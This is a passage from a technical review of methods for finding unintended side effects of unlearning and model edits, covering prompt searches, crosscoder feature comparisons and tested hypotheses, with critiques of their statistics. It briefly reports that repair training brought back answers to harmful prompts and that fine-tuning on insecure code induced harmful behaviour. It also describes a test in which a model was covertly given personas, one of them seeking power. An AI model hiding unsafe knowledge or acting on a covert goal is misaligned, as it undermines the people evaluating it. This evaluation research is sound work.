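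To estimate how common a loss is, a developer can use these failures only to choose topics. If the edited model fails the mushroom question, the developer could write 100 new questions about wild food without looking at that model's replies, then compare both models on all of them. That gives an unbiased failure rate for wild food, but not for the average topic, because the search chose wild food. To estimate the average rate across topics, the developer has to draw topics at random.

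### Damage that follows the form of an answer

After NPOGD, several of the model's replies broke down at the start of a numbered list. When asked how to lose weight, it began sensibly but then kept repeating "1." Harmful instructions are often written as numbered steps, so unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to write such lists on any subject.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of damage in models that read both images and text. The researchers took patterns from harmful replies in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", and asked for the same patterns on harmless topics such as gardening. They didn't select the prompts for causing failures, so the results don't have the bias of the latent prompts.

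After RMU, the average grade of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies fell from 7.17 to 1.47. Scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed, though the score on a third, VizWiz, fell from 39.6 to 31.7. A method that penalises KL divergence reduced the grade to 2.85, even though the model still fulfilled 60% of harmful requests, compared with 65% before. On a smaller Qwen model, the same method left the grade almost unchanged. The models may have become worse at writing in general, so showing that the pattern itself causes the failures would require a comparison with harmless prompts that call for other kinds of answer.

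You et al. also propose a way to protect these patterns during unlearning. On LLaVA, the method removed all harmful responses and kept the average grade at 7.07, but on Qwen it raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from 17% to 80%. One of the paper's tables also still has unfilled entries, so the results are best treated as preliminary.

### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it further on the adjacent and latent prompts. Ordinary training eliminated the lowest grades on adjacent prompts, but the model again answered 10% of the harmful prompts. Training to minimise KL divergence from the original model also eliminated the lowest grades, but the model again answered 90% of the harmful prompts.

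None of the prompts used in the repair asked for harmful information, so most of that information must have survived the unlearning. A new search after the repair found prompts that received the lowest grade 65.5% of the time after ordinary training and 15.0% after KL training. The lower figure may only mean that KL training had nearly restored the original model.

They then put the failures into the retain set and unlearned again from the original model. The new retain set had 600 latent prompts, 100 adjacent prompts and 117 questions from TruthfulQA. They repeated this for three rounds, running a new search after each one. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the share of adjacent prompts with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. Each round was a single run, so chance may explain much of this variation.

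Performance on the latent prompts in the retain set recovered only partly. In the first round, the share of these prompts with the lowest grade fell from 90% to 62%, even though the model had trained on those exact prompts. New searches found failures as easily as before. Ko and colleagues concluded that developers need to predict which knowledge is at risk before they start unlearning. Su and colleagues' method attempts this by predicting damage from the distance between texts.

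### Comparing features inside the models

An edit also changes a model's internal activations, which a developer can inspect without writing any questions. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, run the original and edited models on the same 200 million tokens of general text and record the activations at layer 14. They then train a crosscoder, a small network that describes both models' activations with one shared set of features. If $a^{(0)}$ and $a^{(1)}$ are the original and edited models' activations for the same input, then

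$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\Psi([a^{(0)};a^{(1)}])\big),\qquad \hat a^{(0)}=zD^{(0)},\qquad \hat a^{(1)}=zD^{(1)}.$$

The encoder $\Psi$ computes the strengths of roughly 100,000 features, and TopK sets all but the strongest to zero. The matrices $D^{(0)}$ and $D^{(1)}$ then reconstruct each model's activations. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error. Because both models share the features, the edit has weakened any feature that contributes much less to the edited model's reconstruction than to the original's.

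MNEME predicts damage in the subjects whose features the edit changed. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model then assigns the description to a subject such as religion. The method needs activations from both the original and edited models, but not the data used for the edit.

Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then compared MNEME's predictions with the MMLU subjects that had got worse. MNEME was right for 96%, 98% and 92% of subjects, although the paper's abstract says up to 95%. Random guessing was right for 47%, and GPT-4o also did much worse than MNEME when it made predictions from the name of the unlearned subject.

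Accuracy can be misleading when most subjects have the same outcome. If only five of the 57 MMLU subjects had got worse, a prediction that none had would be right for 91% of them. Kassem and colleagues don't say how many subjects got worse or how large a drop in score they counted as worse, so it is unclear how much of MNEME's accuracy comes from correctly identifying those subjects.

In other experiments, MNEME looked for harmful behaviour that fine-tuning had caused.

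| Fine-tuning | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary instruction data | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

On ordinary instruction data, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME when told only the type of fine-tuning, without access to the model. For the first two rows, the paper reports that every effect MNEME flagged was real. Given MNEME's other scores, this is possible only if every item in the test was a real effect. A method that flagged everything would then have scored 100%, so neither test measures MNEME's false-alarm rate.

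Kassem and colleagues also report 92.2% accuracy at predicting which MMLU-Pro subjects' scores fell after training on insecure code, but the figures in that comparison are inconsistent. They report no false alarms for random guesses, which would require every subject's score to have fallen. In that case MNEME could not have had any false alarms on the same test, but they report some.

MNEME has the same difficulty with rare topics as mean KL. The crosscoder is trained to reduce average error over general text, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for a topic that seldom appears there. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may need extra text to cover rare abilities, but a developer can add that text only after identifying the topic. A weakened feature also doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge, so developers still need to test the model with questions on the predicted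 subjects.

### Describing differences and testing the descriptions

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare the models' written replies. They group prompts by similar content and give every prompt to both models. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each model and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ.

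They then test the hypothesis on new replies. A cheaper Qwen model receives the hypothesis and a single reply, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the original model. These scores are used to calculate an AUC, the probability that a random reply from the original model scores higher than a random reply from the edited one. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis does not help tell the models apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A statistical correction for testing many hypotheses aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those accepted.

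To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. The method identified the persona in every run, even from groups of prompts about other subjects. These changes were large, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect small ones.

They then applied the method to three real changes, using prompts from TruthfulQA, Persona (statements about values and personality) and BOLD (the opening words of Wikipedia sentences). The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

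| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | BOLD (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 12.7 | 37.3 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 0.67 | 10 |

A small number of ROME edits had a striking effect on Llama 3 8B. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. The edited model brought up Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts and described entertainers as political figures. Persona's usual yes-or-no scores barely reflected this, as the probability of agreement changed by only about 0.015 on average.

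The Harry Potter unlearning had no detectable effect on Persona prompts and almost none on TruthfulQA. On BOLD, the unlearned Llama 2 7B more often left sentences unfinished, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. The unlearning targeted names and entities in the books, and the model has to complete facts about entities on BOLD, whereas Persona's prompts are about opinions. A developer who tested only on Persona would have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

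The highest AUC for the unlearned model was 0.644, which Pope and colleagues interpret as a mild effect. But AUC is also an average over the replies in a group. If an edit made a share $s$ of replies unmistakably different and left the rest unchanged, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=s+\tfrac12(1-s)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{2}.$$

An AUC of 0.644 could therefore mean a slight change in every reply or a severe failure in 29% of them.

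The same formula shows how much damage a null result can hide. With $N$ scored replies, the smallest AUC that passes the test is about

$$0.5+\frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}},$$

where $z$ depends on how strict the threshold is. Pope and colleagues used 400 replies per hypothesis for the unlearned model, which gives a minimum of about 0.60 at the strictest threshold for 135 hypotheses. An edit that ruined 10% of the replies in a group would produce an AUC of only 0.55 and would probably go undetected. GPT-5 also has to notice the difference among 20 replies before the method can test it. With replies limited to 112 tokens, failures that appear only later in a long answer would be missed as well.

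### Cost, false alarms and null results

| | Trained question generator | MNEME | Tested descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training a generator for each edited model | Training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens | About $0.09 per hypothesis, plus generating the replies |
| Access required | Replies from both models | Activations from both models | Replies from both models |
| Protection against false alarms | Filters and the original model's replies | None measured reliably | Statistical test on new replies |
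| Role of other models | Write, filter and grade | Describe features and assign subjects | Propose and test hypotheses |

The tested hypotheses are cheap enough to use routinely. The 200 for the unlearned model cost about $19 in fees, or $0.093 each, although Pope and colleagues also had to generate tens of thousands of replies.

A poor judge model affects these methods differently. In the search by Ko and colleagues, the generator earns rewards from the judge, so it could learn to write questions on which the judge makes mistakes. The gibberish in their examples suggests that most of the failures are real, and three different judges broadly agreed on them. In the method of Pope and colleagues, the judge's input doesn't show which model wrote a reply, so the judge's mistakes usually hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

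The choice of judge still changes the results considerably. For the Harry Potter model, Pope and colleagues accepted about 10 hypotheses with Qwen as the judge, one with Gemini and two with GPT-5 nano. For the ROME edits, they accepted 88 with Qwen, 42 with Gemini and 50 with GPT-5 nano. The weaker judges probably missed real effects, so a developer who finds nothing should try a second judge before accepting the result.

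An accepted hypothesis may be only partly true. A description that mentions both political digressions and a greater willingness to deceive could be accepted because of the digressions alone. Pope and colleagues therefore treat accepted hypotheses as signs of a difference that need further testing. The error rate may also be higher than 5% on TruthfulQA, because each group has only about 54 questions and the test has to treat several replies to the same question as independent.

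The methods also differ in what a null result would mean. Ko and colleagues found failures after every unlearning method they tried, so their experiments don't show how their search behaves on a model with little damage. Running the search on a copy of the original model would show how many apparent failures come from the search itself. If MNEME finds nothing, the edit may still have damaged topics too rare to have their own features. A null result from the tested descriptions is the easiest to interpret, because the number of replies roughly limits how often a describable difference could occur within each group of prompts.
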